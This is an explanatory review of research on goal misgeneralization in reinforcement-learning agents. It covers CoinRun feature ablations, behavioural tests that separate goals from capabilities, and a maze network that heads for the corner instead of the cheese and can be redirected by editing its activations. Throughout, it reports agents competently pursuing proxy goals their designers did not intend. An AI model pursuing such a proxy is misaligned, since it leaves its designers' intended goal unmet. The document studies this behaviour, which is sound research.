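|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Removing the saw feature made deaths by saw about 34 times as common and left the agent's other abilities intact. Removing the enemy feature had a similar effect on deaths from enemies moving left. Deaths from enemies moving right also rose, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

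The network's ability to avoid hazards thus has separate parts for different kinds of object. This supports the context-bound reading only weakly, because Agent A could show the same pattern. If someone erased the saws from its map, it would run into saws but still dodge enemies perfectly well. The edits show that the network has separate *detectors* for different hazards, but not whether one general avoidance routine uses all the detectors or each has its own practised response. An experimenter could learn more by activating the saw feature at the position of a harmless new object. If the agent jumped over the object cleanly whatever its size and speed, that would suggest a general routine.

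The network must have more ways of detecting saws than the table implies. When Hilton and colleagues made the saws invisible, the unedited network died on them in 32.20% of levels. The edit had produced only about 39% of the resulting increase in deaths, and further attempts reached only about half without damaging other abilities. They suspect that the network recognizes objects by small configurations of pixels, which would fit its having several overlapping cues for the same saw.

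### "The agent's goal" and "the agent's skill"

"The agent's goal is to go right" still summarizes the agent's behavior well, and it would have predicted all 114 passages through the wall. But it describes only the actor, and the critic's output does not match it. None of these studies provides evidence that the phrase also names a component that the rest of the network uses. The divisions that Hilton and colleagues found in their network are between kinds of object. The coin feature is in the same layer as the saw feature, and both represent objects on the screen that shift the value estimate up or down.

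Behavioural results suggest that goals can also be made up of separate parts. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, agents trained on one object and then another kept a preference for colours and shapes that only the first object had. Such an agent has several attractions of different strengths, and "its goal" is shorthand for whichever one determines its behaviour.

The same doubt applies to the agent's skill. Networks that Hilton and colleagues trained on only 100 levels completed more than 99.9% of those levels but about 63% of new ones. The critic's estimate in such a network rose smoothly over a run, as if the network had memorized how many steps were left, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. Its performance on familiar levels would have suggested a skill that it largely lacked. Networks trained on 100,000 levels completed more than 99% of new ones, so they did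 have the skill.

An agent can also lose part of a skill while keeping the rest. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built a platform game in which they could change one aspect of the picture at a time while keeping the physics and rewards fixed. New backgrounds and lighting often made the agents' success collapse, whereas changing the character's appearance did comparatively little harm. Under several of the changes, the agents kept moving forward but stopped completing the task, so whether their skill survived depends on whether it is measured by forward motion or by completed levels.

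## Testing for a goal from behaviour alone

To claim that an agent's capability generalized but its goal did not, researchers need a way to tell the two apart. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. each proposed one. Because both methods rely only on the agent's behaviour, researchers can apply them to a network that nobody understands, but cannot use them to show that the network has separate parts for capabilities and goals.

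### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues adapted their definition from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). That paper builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people can predict a system either from its mechanism or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It compares two kinds of description. A *device* description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an *agent* description names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

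Langosco and colleagues write the two descriptions as mixtures:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

τ is a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one run. R is a reward function, used here as a candidate goal, and η_agt(R) is the probability the observer gave that goal before watching. p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce this trajectory. Summing over all candidate goals gives p_agt(τ), the probability of the run if the system is pursuing some goal. In the second line, d is a fixed rule for choosing actions, and p_dev(τ) is the probability of the run if the system is following some such rule.

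Under Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the changed environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ), on average, for the trajectories it produces there. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate goal R after the run is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R), and the goals with the highest probabilities are the likely behavioural objectives.

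### Eight million to one

To check the definition, Langosco and colleagues calculated both mixtures for paths on a 20-by-20 grid. They used a script, rather than a trained network, to generate paths that imitated different kinds of success and failure. For goal misgeneralization, the script moved the goal to a random square and took the shortest route to the goal's old position. For capability failure, it started at an unfamiliar square and moved at random for 50 steps, unless it reached the one route the simulated agent was meant to have learned, which it then followed.

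The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so a lower score means a better prediction. The odds are for an observer who initially considered agent and device equally likely.

| Scripted path | Agent score | Device score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, shortest route to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 3.6 million to 1 for agent |
| Goal moved, shortest route to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 8 million to 1 for agent |
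| Goal moved, shortest route to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 490 million to 1 for agent |
| Unfamiliar start, random wandering | 72 | 69 | 20 to 1 for device |

A score of 14.1 means that the agent mixture gave the misgeneralizing path a probability of about 1 in 1.3 million. The device mixture gave it about 1 in 11 trillion. Both numbers are tiny because a path has many steps, but the first is about 8 million times as large. For the capability failure, the difference of 3 points favours the device by about 20 to 1. (Langosco and colleagues give a 6.74% probability that this path came from an agent, which is closer to 14 to 1. The scores are rounded.)

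The definition therefore sorts these four cases as intended, but the "device" verdict on the random path is less informative than it looks. A rule that picked each of the four directions with equal probability would score 50 × ln 4 ≈ 69.3 on a random path of 50 steps, almost exactly the device score. So the device mixture predicted the path about as well as chance, and the agent mixture did slightly worse. The test separated purposeful movement from noise, but none of the four scripts was an orderly set of habits, which is the case that matters for the context-bound reading.

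### A planner and a table of arrows

Suppose one program stores a target square and works out the shortest route to it. Another stores no target, only a table with an arrow for each of the 400 squares, and the arrows happen to lead along the same routes to the same square. Both programs produce the same τ. Since p_agt and p_dev are calculated from τ alone, both programs get the same scores and the same odds. The same goes for the toy agents A and B when they run with the coin moved.

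The table could not count as a device in the gridworld test, though it might seem that it should, because the device descriptions were too limited to include it. Devices had a large handicap because they could respond only to the type of square in front of them (empty, wall, start or goal), whereas agents knew their row and column.

Removing the handicap wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a path runs straight for 13 steps across an open grid, and any table of arrows counts as a device. If all four directions are equally likely beforehand, each arrow on the path adds ln 4 to the device score, for a total of 18.0. The agent description must specify one target among 400 squares, which adds ln 400, or 6.0, and allowing for an unknown rate of random slips adds another 2.6. The odds still favour the agent by about 12,000 to 1, even if the program that produced the path was the table. One target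 is a shorter description than 13 arrows, which makes it a good way to predict the path but isn't evidence about how the program stores its instructions.

Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that an entirely reactive system can still lend itself strongly to a description in terms of goals. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which can play at a high level without searching through future moves. Describing the network's mechanism would take a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line.

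They also show how much the result depends on the observer's choices. If devices can be any computer program, then one of the devices is a route-planner with a goal written into it. A device description of an agent is then longer than the agent description by at most a fixed amount, however long the observer watches. They suggest penalizing programs that take longer to run, but agent descriptions aren't penalized for the computation their planning takes, so everything may start to look like an agent. Their remedy is to penalize the agent descriptions too. These repairs are sensible for a measure of prediction, but if the measure detected a component of the system, the answer wouldn't depend on how the observer set the penalties.

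For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues argued from the agent's behaviour and plausible proxies, without computing the mixtures. They acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over goals is generally hard and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

### Goals as a kind of capability

Shah and colleagues define both terms by tasks, so the definition isn't limited to reinforcement learning. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. Tuning could mean rewording its instructions or training it further on a little data. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it can be viewed as solving the task without any tuning. They call the definition of capability provisional and hope for a better one.

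On these definitions, every goal is also a capability. Shah and colleagues describe consistent goals as "exactly those capabilities of a model that are exhibited without any tuning". Let C be the set of tasks that people could quickly tune the model to do in the test setting, and G the set of tasks it already does there, so that G is a subset of C. Saying that the capability generalized but the goal didn't then means, roughly, that the intended task is still in C but no longer in G, while some other task is in G.

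A system could pass this test without having separate components for its goal and its capabilities. The paper's summary of the agent that follows a partner around coloured spheres lists "imitate demonstration" as the misgeneralized goal and "imitating another agent" as one of the capabilities, so the same behaviour appears under both headings. A bundle of habits could also meet the condition about tuning, because habits that suited the old task may be useful in the new one.

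Shah and colleagues' definition improves on Definition 2.1 in one respect, by requiring the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. If an agent heads straight for a moved coin but can't cross the last chasm, its reward is low and its path is clearly goal-directed, so Definition 2.1, taken literally, counts this as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure because the agent can't complete the task.

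They also look for a *non-trivial* task on which the model does nearly as well as possible. The task must be non-trivial because every policy is perfect at the task of doing exactly what it does.

### One policy, many planners and rewards

That trivial task is a version of a more general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) asks whether an observer who knew everything about a person's behaviour could work out what the person wants. People make mistakes, so the observer has to infer both what the person wants and how the person turns those wants into action. A *planner* p, which contains all the person's skill and mistakes, takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

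"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner returns the same policy whatever reward function it receives. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

Their subject is human beings, but the proof applies equally to a game-playing network. They single out three pairs that anyone can construct from any policy. For the CoinRun agent, these are:

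| Planner | Reward | What the run past the coin would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the CoinRun agent's moves whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | The agent wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the move the agent makes in each situation, 0 for any other | The agent wants to make exactly these moves and always succeeds |
| Takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward | −1 for the move the agent makes in each situation, 0 for any other | The agent wants to avoid these moves and fails every time |

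No one would offer these as serious accounts of the agent, but more reasonable pairs have the same problem. One combines a competent planner with a reward for reaching the right-hand end of the level, which would mean the agent kept its capability but has the wrong goal. Another combines a reward for the coin with a planner that always acts as though the coin were at the right-hand end, which would mean the agent has the right goal but a defective capability. The first is the usual description of CoinRun, but both pairs reproduce every move, so the agent's moves alone don't establish it.

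Watching an agent in enough environments can resolve some ambiguities about its goals if the observer can assume that it acts optimally. Without that assumption, more testing of the same kind wouldn't help, because every new result is compatible with some combination of goals and mistakes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the observer knows the agent's policy perfectly from the start and still can't determine its goals from the policy alone.

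### Does the simplest account win?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't identify the goal by choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a thing. Applying the planner p to the reward R in any compatible pair yields the policy in one short step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in the table each consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are all close to the minimum. Every pair also has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. For example, a skilled planner that has the goal of reaching the right-hand end behaves the same way as a planner that has the goal of avoiding that end but does everything backwards, and describing the second pair takes little more than two extra minus signs.

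They also argue that the account people would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes. This part is a conjecture, and the case for it is weaker. A reasonable account may be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain it and would be slightly longer. The argument may also apply too widely. Physicists could "explain" any series of events with an empty initial state and a law that these events then happen, but nobody concludes that simplicity is useless in physics.

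The objection has some force for a person, whose behaviour might really come from something like desires and reasoning, but less for the CoinRun agent. "Goes right, competently" is a short description, but it leaves out the level where an agent of this kind stayed at the left and never got past the monsters, along with any other quirks of the network. An exact description has to include all of these in the planner, so the goal makes up a negligible part of its length. Simplicity might still favour the goal of reaching the right-hand end over the opposite goal, but by a margin so small that it could depend on the choice of programming language.

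### The assumptions that choose a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and propose looking for a minimal set of them.

The gridworld test already assumes that each candidate reward is for reaching a single square, and that an agent takes a best available move except for random slips. These assumptions determine which of the two accounts of a moved goal the test supports. A system that wants the goal but always looks for it in the old place is making a *systematic* mistake. The model allows only random mistakes, so it has to classify the system as wanting the old place. The finding that the capability survived and the goal didn't therefore follows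 partly from the assumption that mistakes are random.

When an agent pursues the wrong thing, it is often reasonable to assume that its goal is wrong rather than its beliefs. An agent that wanted the coin but was wrong about its location should change course on seeing it, and the CoinRun agent runs past coins in plain view. An observer who still said that it wanted the coin would have to suppose a mistake that no evidence corrects, which would be a strange use of "want". This is a good reason to describe the agent as having the wrong goal. However, the reason rests on how people use the word "want", and an agent with only a set of habits could fit that usage as well as one with a stored target.

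A newer measure also depends on assumptions. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) calculate how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. To allow for imperfect agents, the prediction uses the level of competence that best fits the system's behaviour. In their example, a mouse must go left or right to reach some cheese. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that the formula could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than random, but researchers would have to choose to make this simple change.

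Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their arguments concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Adding a condition to any goal gives another goal, and it's generally hard to tell which of them the behaviour is directed at. In CoinRun, the permeable wall separated "reach the wall" from "go right" but didn't rule out other candidates, such as going right only while the path is clear.

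They are right that a score of how well a goal predicts behaviour describes the fit between a model and a system. But their conclusion is too strong if it means that such measurements are worthless. The score is useful to anyone who has to anticipate what a system will do, and it is enough to support the behavioural claim that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal.

A method by Tom Everitt and colleagues addresses part of the difficulty. It first measures what an agent can do in controlled tasks, then works out the best the agent could achieve with those abilities, and finally measures how fully the agent uses them for a given goal. In CoinRun, an experimenter could first check that the agent can get onto a certain kind of ledge when its way forward leads over one. If the agent then ignored a coin on such a ledge, inability to reach the coin would no longer be a plausible explanation.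 This result would not show whether the ability and the preference are separate parts of the network.

### Looking for the goal inside

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to observers who know only an agent's policy. A researcher who can also inspect the network can reject the table of arrows if the network clearly doesn't contain one. The proof doesn't count against the separable reading, because an agent could have a distinct goal component that nobody could identify from its behaviour alone.

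Researchers who can inspect the network still need a criterion for identifying its goal. In the CoinRun network, the critic is the obvious candidate for a goal component, but it isn't used to choose the agent's moves.

Automatic detectors can also measure the wrong thing. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers to rate how goal-directed a policy is. To check them, they swapped the actions of a set of policies in pairs, so that each policy generally did something different but still stayed put wherever it had before. The ratings didn't change. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something other than goal-directedness, such as how often a policy stays put.

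A better criterion for the structural claim is retargeting, which counts a component as a goal if changing it redirects the agent without reducing its skill. This also assumes a definition of a goal, but the separable reading relies on the same definition.

Even an agent with labelled parts can fail in ways that are hard to assign to one of them. The target-evaluating agents in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mingde Zhao's 2025 thesis, are an example. Their evaluator learns to estimate D(s, g), the number of steps the agent would need to get from situation s to target g. After each step to a new situation s′, training moves the estimate towards 1 + D(s′, g). D(s′, g) is 0 if the agent has reached the target and infinite if the run has ended without success.

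In one of Zhao's examples, an agent can pick up a sword and a shield in either order. Once it has the sword, it can no longer reach the state of having only the shield. If it pursues that state anyway, the bad target looks like a failure of its goal, but the cause is a wrong estimate of what it can reach, which Zhao also counts as a failure of capability. The estimate also depends on the agent's policy, so a target that a clumsy agent can't reach may be sensible for a skilled one.

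This overlap concerns the intermediate targets an agent sets for itself, and it doesn't show that a final goal such as getting the coin must depend on skill. It does give an observer another explanation to consider, which is that an agent with an evaluator of this kind might run past the coin because it wrongly judged the coin out of reach. The CoinRun network was not built with such an evaluator, but the two agents' paths would look the same.

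## When the maze agent goes for the cheese and when for the corner

The CoinRun agent makes the same mistake almost every time, so its behaviour reveals little about what determines its target. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, and one of these agents is less consistent. It goes to the cheese in some mazes, but in others it ignores the cheese and heads for the top right, where the cheese was during training.

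### The maze and the fixed corner

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suggested a maze in which the location of the reward could become a proxy. Langosco and colleagues built one by adapting another Procgen game. A program generates each maze without loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left. At each step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and either chooses one of four directions or stays put. Reaching the cheese earns 10 points and ends the run.

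In the simplest version, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When the team later put the cheese on random squares, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The mouse always had the cheese in view, whereas the CoinRun agent could lose sight of a coin that had scrolled off the screen.

Moving the cheese, like moving the coin, demands little extra skill from the agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a rebuilt version of the maze with the cheese in the top-left corner. Agents that had rarely or never seen cheese outside that corner in training still scored high on reaching the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They had kept the ability to reach the place where they had nearly always needed to go.

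### A network with two destinations

Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze networks. They trained the first with the cheese always on the top-right square, the second with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 2 by 2 squares, and so on up to 15 by 15. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) concentrated on the 5 by 5 network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

In training, the cheese could be on any open square of the 5 by 5 region, so a mouse that walked to the corner and stopped would often have missed it. The network therefore had to learn to respond to cheese. But the routes to the cheese and the corner were the same for most of the way and almost always split inside that region. As a result, training rewarded the mouse for leaving the corner route to reach the cheese almost exclusively when the cheese was close to both the mouse and the corner.

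Mini and colleagues call the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split the *decision square*. They ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 new mazes, then discarded mazes with cheese in the training region and mazes with no decision square, where the mouse has no choice to make. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. Unlike the network trained with cheese fixed in the corner, this one does what its designers wanted more often than not.

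The team then tried to predict the outcome from measurements of each maze. They used logistic regression, which gives each measurement a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of an outcome. If p is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, their final model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ − b₁ × d(cheese, corner) − b₂ × s(decision square, cheese) − b₃ × d(decision square, cheese),

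where d is straight-line distance, s is the number of steps along the corridors, and the weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ are positive. The mouse is thus less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese is far from the corner or far from the decision square, by either measure of distance.

| Measurements used | Outcomes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
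| All but the straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| All but the steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| All but the straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The three measurements eliminate nearly two-fifths of the wrong guesses. Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable, because the mouse's moves are partly random. If the network gives the cheese branch a probability of 0.8 in some maze, nobody can correctly predict the mouse's turn there more than 80% of the time.

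The distance between the cheese and the corner matters most, as one would expect from the training. The mouse goes for the cheese most reliably in mazes like those where doing so earned a reward.

### Cheese on the other side of a wall

Suppose the cheese is 12 steps from the decision square in two mazes. In a straight line, it is two squares away in the first maze, just behind a wall, and ten squares away in the second. An agent that chose between the cheese and the corner by the number of steps to each should treat the two mazes alike. According to the regression, the network is more likely to go for the cheese behind the wall, even though its input shows the whole maze, including the wall. Mini and colleagues conclude that its pursuit of cheese is "perceptually activated" by visual closeness.

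If this effect is real, it is a problem for the simplest version of the separable reading, in which a route-finder works with two stored targets of fixed value. But it is the least certain of the three effects. Straight-line distance and step distance to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so the regression can't easily separate their effects, and dropping either one lowers its accuracy by less than a percentage point. When the team repeated the analysis on another 10,000 mazes, dropping straight-line distance didn't lower accuracy at all.

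The other networks give mixed support for an effect of straight-line distance to the cheese. Mini and colleagues fitted the same model to 13 networks, trained on regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15. In all 13, the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when it was more steps away or farther from the corner. Straight-line distance to the cheese had a weight of exactly zero in three networks and a slightly positive effect in another. The zeros don't prove that the effect is absent, because each fit used only about 550 mazes and the method is designed to set the weights of redundant measurements to zero. The effect probably exists in the 5 by 5 network, but it may not be a general feature of agents trained this way.

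The team's first analysis included a fourth factor, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5 by 5 region. Contrary to their expectation, the mouse seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was far from the region. But when distance was the only factor, the effect reversed, and its predictions were slightly worse than always guessing "cheese".

In a follow-up, the team dismissed this factor as a statistical artifact. The decision square, the cheese and the corner form a triangle, so the distances between them constrain one another, and a regression can give one distance too much weight and compensate with another. They started with eleven measurements and kept the six that beat the baseline on their own, which eliminated the suspicious factor. They refitted those six on 2,000 random splits of the data, and only the three in the final model had effects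 that kept the same sign every time.

Even the two stronger effects don't rule out a single, slightly odd goal, and the team suggested one. An agent might get some value on every turn for being close to the top right and a fixed value for being on the cheese, prefer value sooner rather than later, and not know that touching the cheese ends the run. Such an agent would favour cheese that was few steps away and near the corner. The team doubted that a model like this would match the mouse's behaviour in detail, but they had not checked.

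### Stopping short of the corner

In several mazes, the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the corner and settles well below the top-right region. The team at first dismissed these cases as exceptions but later decided that the agent's goals were richer than the two they had expected to find. The regression doesn't distinguish these runs from runs that end in the corner, because it predicts only whether the mouse reaches the cheese.

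A later experiment put the same network in a maze with no walls and no cheese. The mouse clearly preferred the top-right corner only when it was near the edges, and in the middle it had no consistent direction. The network had never seen an empty maze in training, so this is weak evidence about what it pursues in ordinary ones. But an empty maze is the easiest kind to cross, so an agent that had stored the corner as its target and could find routes in general should have reached it easily.

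Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, also found that agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals rather than a single one. They used a simple environment in which they could specify some goals to the agent explicitly but had to leave others unspecified. The agents' choice between goals was "often inexplicable". Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment select the goal, much as an explicit instruction would, and they call this *implicit goal conditioning*. The unexplained choices might depend on features that nobody has noticed, but they might also be partly random. Mini and colleagues' mouse is a clearer case because they identified some of the features and measured how well these predicted the outcome.

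Implicit goal conditioning is compatible with both readings. The surroundings might trigger different habits, as in the context-bound reading, or they might set a goal slot that a general route-finder then uses. In the second case, the choice of target would depend on context, but the skill of reaching it would remain separate.

A fixed score per object predicted most of the preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents, but the scores don't account for where the objects are. Brown and Young placed each pair of objects in 100 mazes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first, so the effects of distance would largely average out. An agent could prefer red crosses to blue rings overall and still go for a ring whenever one was nearby. A stable ranking of objects can therefore coexist with choices that depend on context.

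### Does the mouse find its way equally well to both?

If the mouse uses the same route-finding mechanism for both destinations, it should make about as few wrong turns on the way to the cheese as on the way to the corner, once the routes are matched for length and difficulty. If it has separate habits for the two, it may make more wrong turns on the way to one than the other. Mini and colleagues' statistics count arrivals at the cheese, not wrong turns, so they don't show which is true.

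Counting arrivals also mixes choice with skill. A mouse that is set on the cheese but has a 1% chance at each step of wandering off for good will reach cheese 40 steps away only about 67% of the time. The effect of step distance in the regression could therefore reflect accumulated slips as well as a weaker attraction. The team tried to isolate the choice by editing some mazes by hand, lengthening the corridor to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. They then looked at the network's probabilities at the decision square and found that the first move towards the cheese had become less likely. This is good evidence that route length affects the choice, though it comes from hand-made examples.

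Another of their measures has a similar problem. For each square of a maze, they took the direct path from the start and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to the moves along it:

P = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t),

where t is the number of steps. With no cheese in the maze, squares near the route to the top right scored higher than squares far from it. Putting cheese on a square raised its score. But consider a path of ten steps. A mouse that is certain of nine moves and torn evenly between two targets at the tenth scores 0.93, and so does a mouse that wants only this square but gives each correct move a probability of 0.93. The score is the same whether the mouse is undecided or slightly incompetent.

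*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* comes closer to separating the two. It analyzes the 5 by 5 network and finds that some channels in the last image-processing layer signal a direction to move (a channel is one of the maps of activity that a layer produces). One of them signals "up". The researcher collected 1,000 mazes with the cheese in its training region and 1,000 with it elsewhere. In all of them, the mouse was on the decision square and the "up" channel had a strong signal. With the cheese in its training region, going up led to the cheese 99.5% of the time, and the mouse almost always went up. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of the mazes, but up led to the cheese in only 39% of them and to the corner in the other 61%.

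In all 2,000 of these mazes, moving up led to at least one of the two targets. When the signal was strong, it marked the start of a real route, and the rest of the network kept following it. This is some evidence that route-finding still works when the target is wrong. However, it covers only one move per maze, and selecting mazes with a strong signal may exclude those where the network was confused.

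The same channel favors moves toward the cheese in some mazes and toward the corner in others. A channel in a shared route-finder would do this, but two separate habits could produce the same pattern, since both would have to use the same few outputs (up, down, left and right). The researcher hypothesizes that many components each favor a particular move in response to different features of the maze, and that the last layers add up their contributions.

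The mouse also reaches cheese on many squares where it never found any in training, which is evidence that its skill isn't tied to one place. The toy Agent B, with its fixed rule "go right", could not do this. The mouse's ability weakens with distance. When the cheese was in the bottom-right corner, the mouse found it about 40% of the time in 15 by 15 mazes and extremely rarely in 25 by 25 mazes. These figures alone don't show whether the mouse stopped pursuing the cheese or couldn't find the way to it.

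Researchers have separated preference from skill in a simpler variant of the maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this preference and extended the experiment to groups of 100 agents that differed only in random seed. The researchers tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and measured its preferences and capabilities separately. The seed alone could change which object an agent preferred. A comparable test of the cheese-seeking mouse would record its wrong turns after it had committed to one branch, and compare runs to the cheese with equally long runs to the corner through the same part of the maze.

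### The DreamerV3 objection

A commenter on the follow-up statistics objected that the network might be too weak to reveal much about capable agents. On this view, the pull of nearby cheese is a flaw that better training would remove, and stronger learners would look increasingly like agents pursuing a single goal. The commenter proposed testing DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), DreamerV3 works on more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch.

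Alexander Turner, who supervised Mini and colleagues' project, replied that the network was not weak for its task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training run, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. He expected DreamerV3 to learn faster but still to miss the cheese in some test mazes.

The two came close to a bet on DreamerV3. The commenter gave even odds that it would reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 99%. Turner said he would be "somewhat surprised" by the first result and "very surprised" by the second, unless the system used its model to plan while acting. The commenter replied that DreamerV3 does no tree search while acting, although the part that chooses actions receives information from the model. The code for both the algorithm and the maze was available, and the commenter offered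 a small bounty, but nobody seems to have published a result.

Turner answered the charge that the network is too small, but he also partly conceded the point. He thought a network of this type was very unlikely to learn an explicit path-finding algorithm, because search is awkward to carry out in its layers. If he was right, the architecture made anything like Agent A unlikely, and the mouse's behaviour is weak evidence about systems that can search.

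The proposed test would be more informative if it included the fixed-corner maze. In the 5 by 5 version, DreamerV3 would have to learn where the cheese was to predict its reward, and it might then look for cheese anywhere. With a fixed corner, the cheese and the corner predict the reward equally well, and a better model of how the mouse moves would not reveal which one the designers intended. If the agent found the cheese almost every time after training on the 5 by 5 version but ran to the corner after training on the fixed-corner version, it would be a capable planner whose target still depended on what varied in training.

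## Redirecting the maze agent by editing its activations

Mini and colleagues tested whether a network's navigation can serve more than one target by editing the activations of the trained 5 by 5 maze network to give it a new destination, then watching where the mouse went. They could steer the mouse to many squares where cheese had never appeared in training, though some squares were much harder to target than others.

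### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The network chooses each move by passing a picture of the maze through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called *activations*, from the previous layer's numbers. Unlike the settings that training adjusts, activations change with each picture, so editing one affects only the current decision, and the researchers have to repeat the edit at every step.

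Mini and colleagues worked on a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the picture, for a total of 32,768 activations. The maze is on a 25 by 25 grid, so each activation corresponds to a patch about one and a half squares wide.

When the team moved the cheese, a spot of positive values moved with it in eleven of the 128 channels. In channel 55, which they used most, the value was usually about 0.6 at the cheese and about −0.2 elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly less likely to pursue cheese and had no other obvious effect.

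They picked these channels by eye, which is not very reliable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) also examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks. In a layer where several channels marked the mouse's position, they found none that marked the cheese alone. They suggested that the network might ignore the cheese at that stage, or the layer's resolution might be too coarse to show it.

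A better test is *resampling*, which replaces some of the activations from one maze with activations from another. Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze and recorded the eleven channels. Then they ran it on a second maze and, halfway through the calculation, overwrote the same channels with the recorded values. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls are very different. When the cheese is in different places, the mouse should behave as if the cheese were where it was in the first maze.

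The team tried this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. Swapping in channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the network's most likely move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 11% shows that the channels also carry other information. The 40% is a stronger result than it looks, because the swap could not have changed the move in every case. The new location might be down the same branch as the old one, or the mouse might have been heading for the corner anyway.

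A second measurement was less clear. Resampling the cheese-tracking channels from a maze with randomly placed cheese changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% across all the open squares of 30 mazes, and resampling them from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the probabilities by 0.88%. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Only the cheese-tracking channels were more sensitive to a change of cheese location, as expected. But even with the cheese in the same place, resampling them affected the mouse's behaviour more than resampling the random channels did. Mini and colleagues suspect that they had picked channels with a large influence on behaviour in general.

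### One number out of 32,768

The team then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese. In many mazes, the mouse walked past the real cheese to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited activation. In others, it ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

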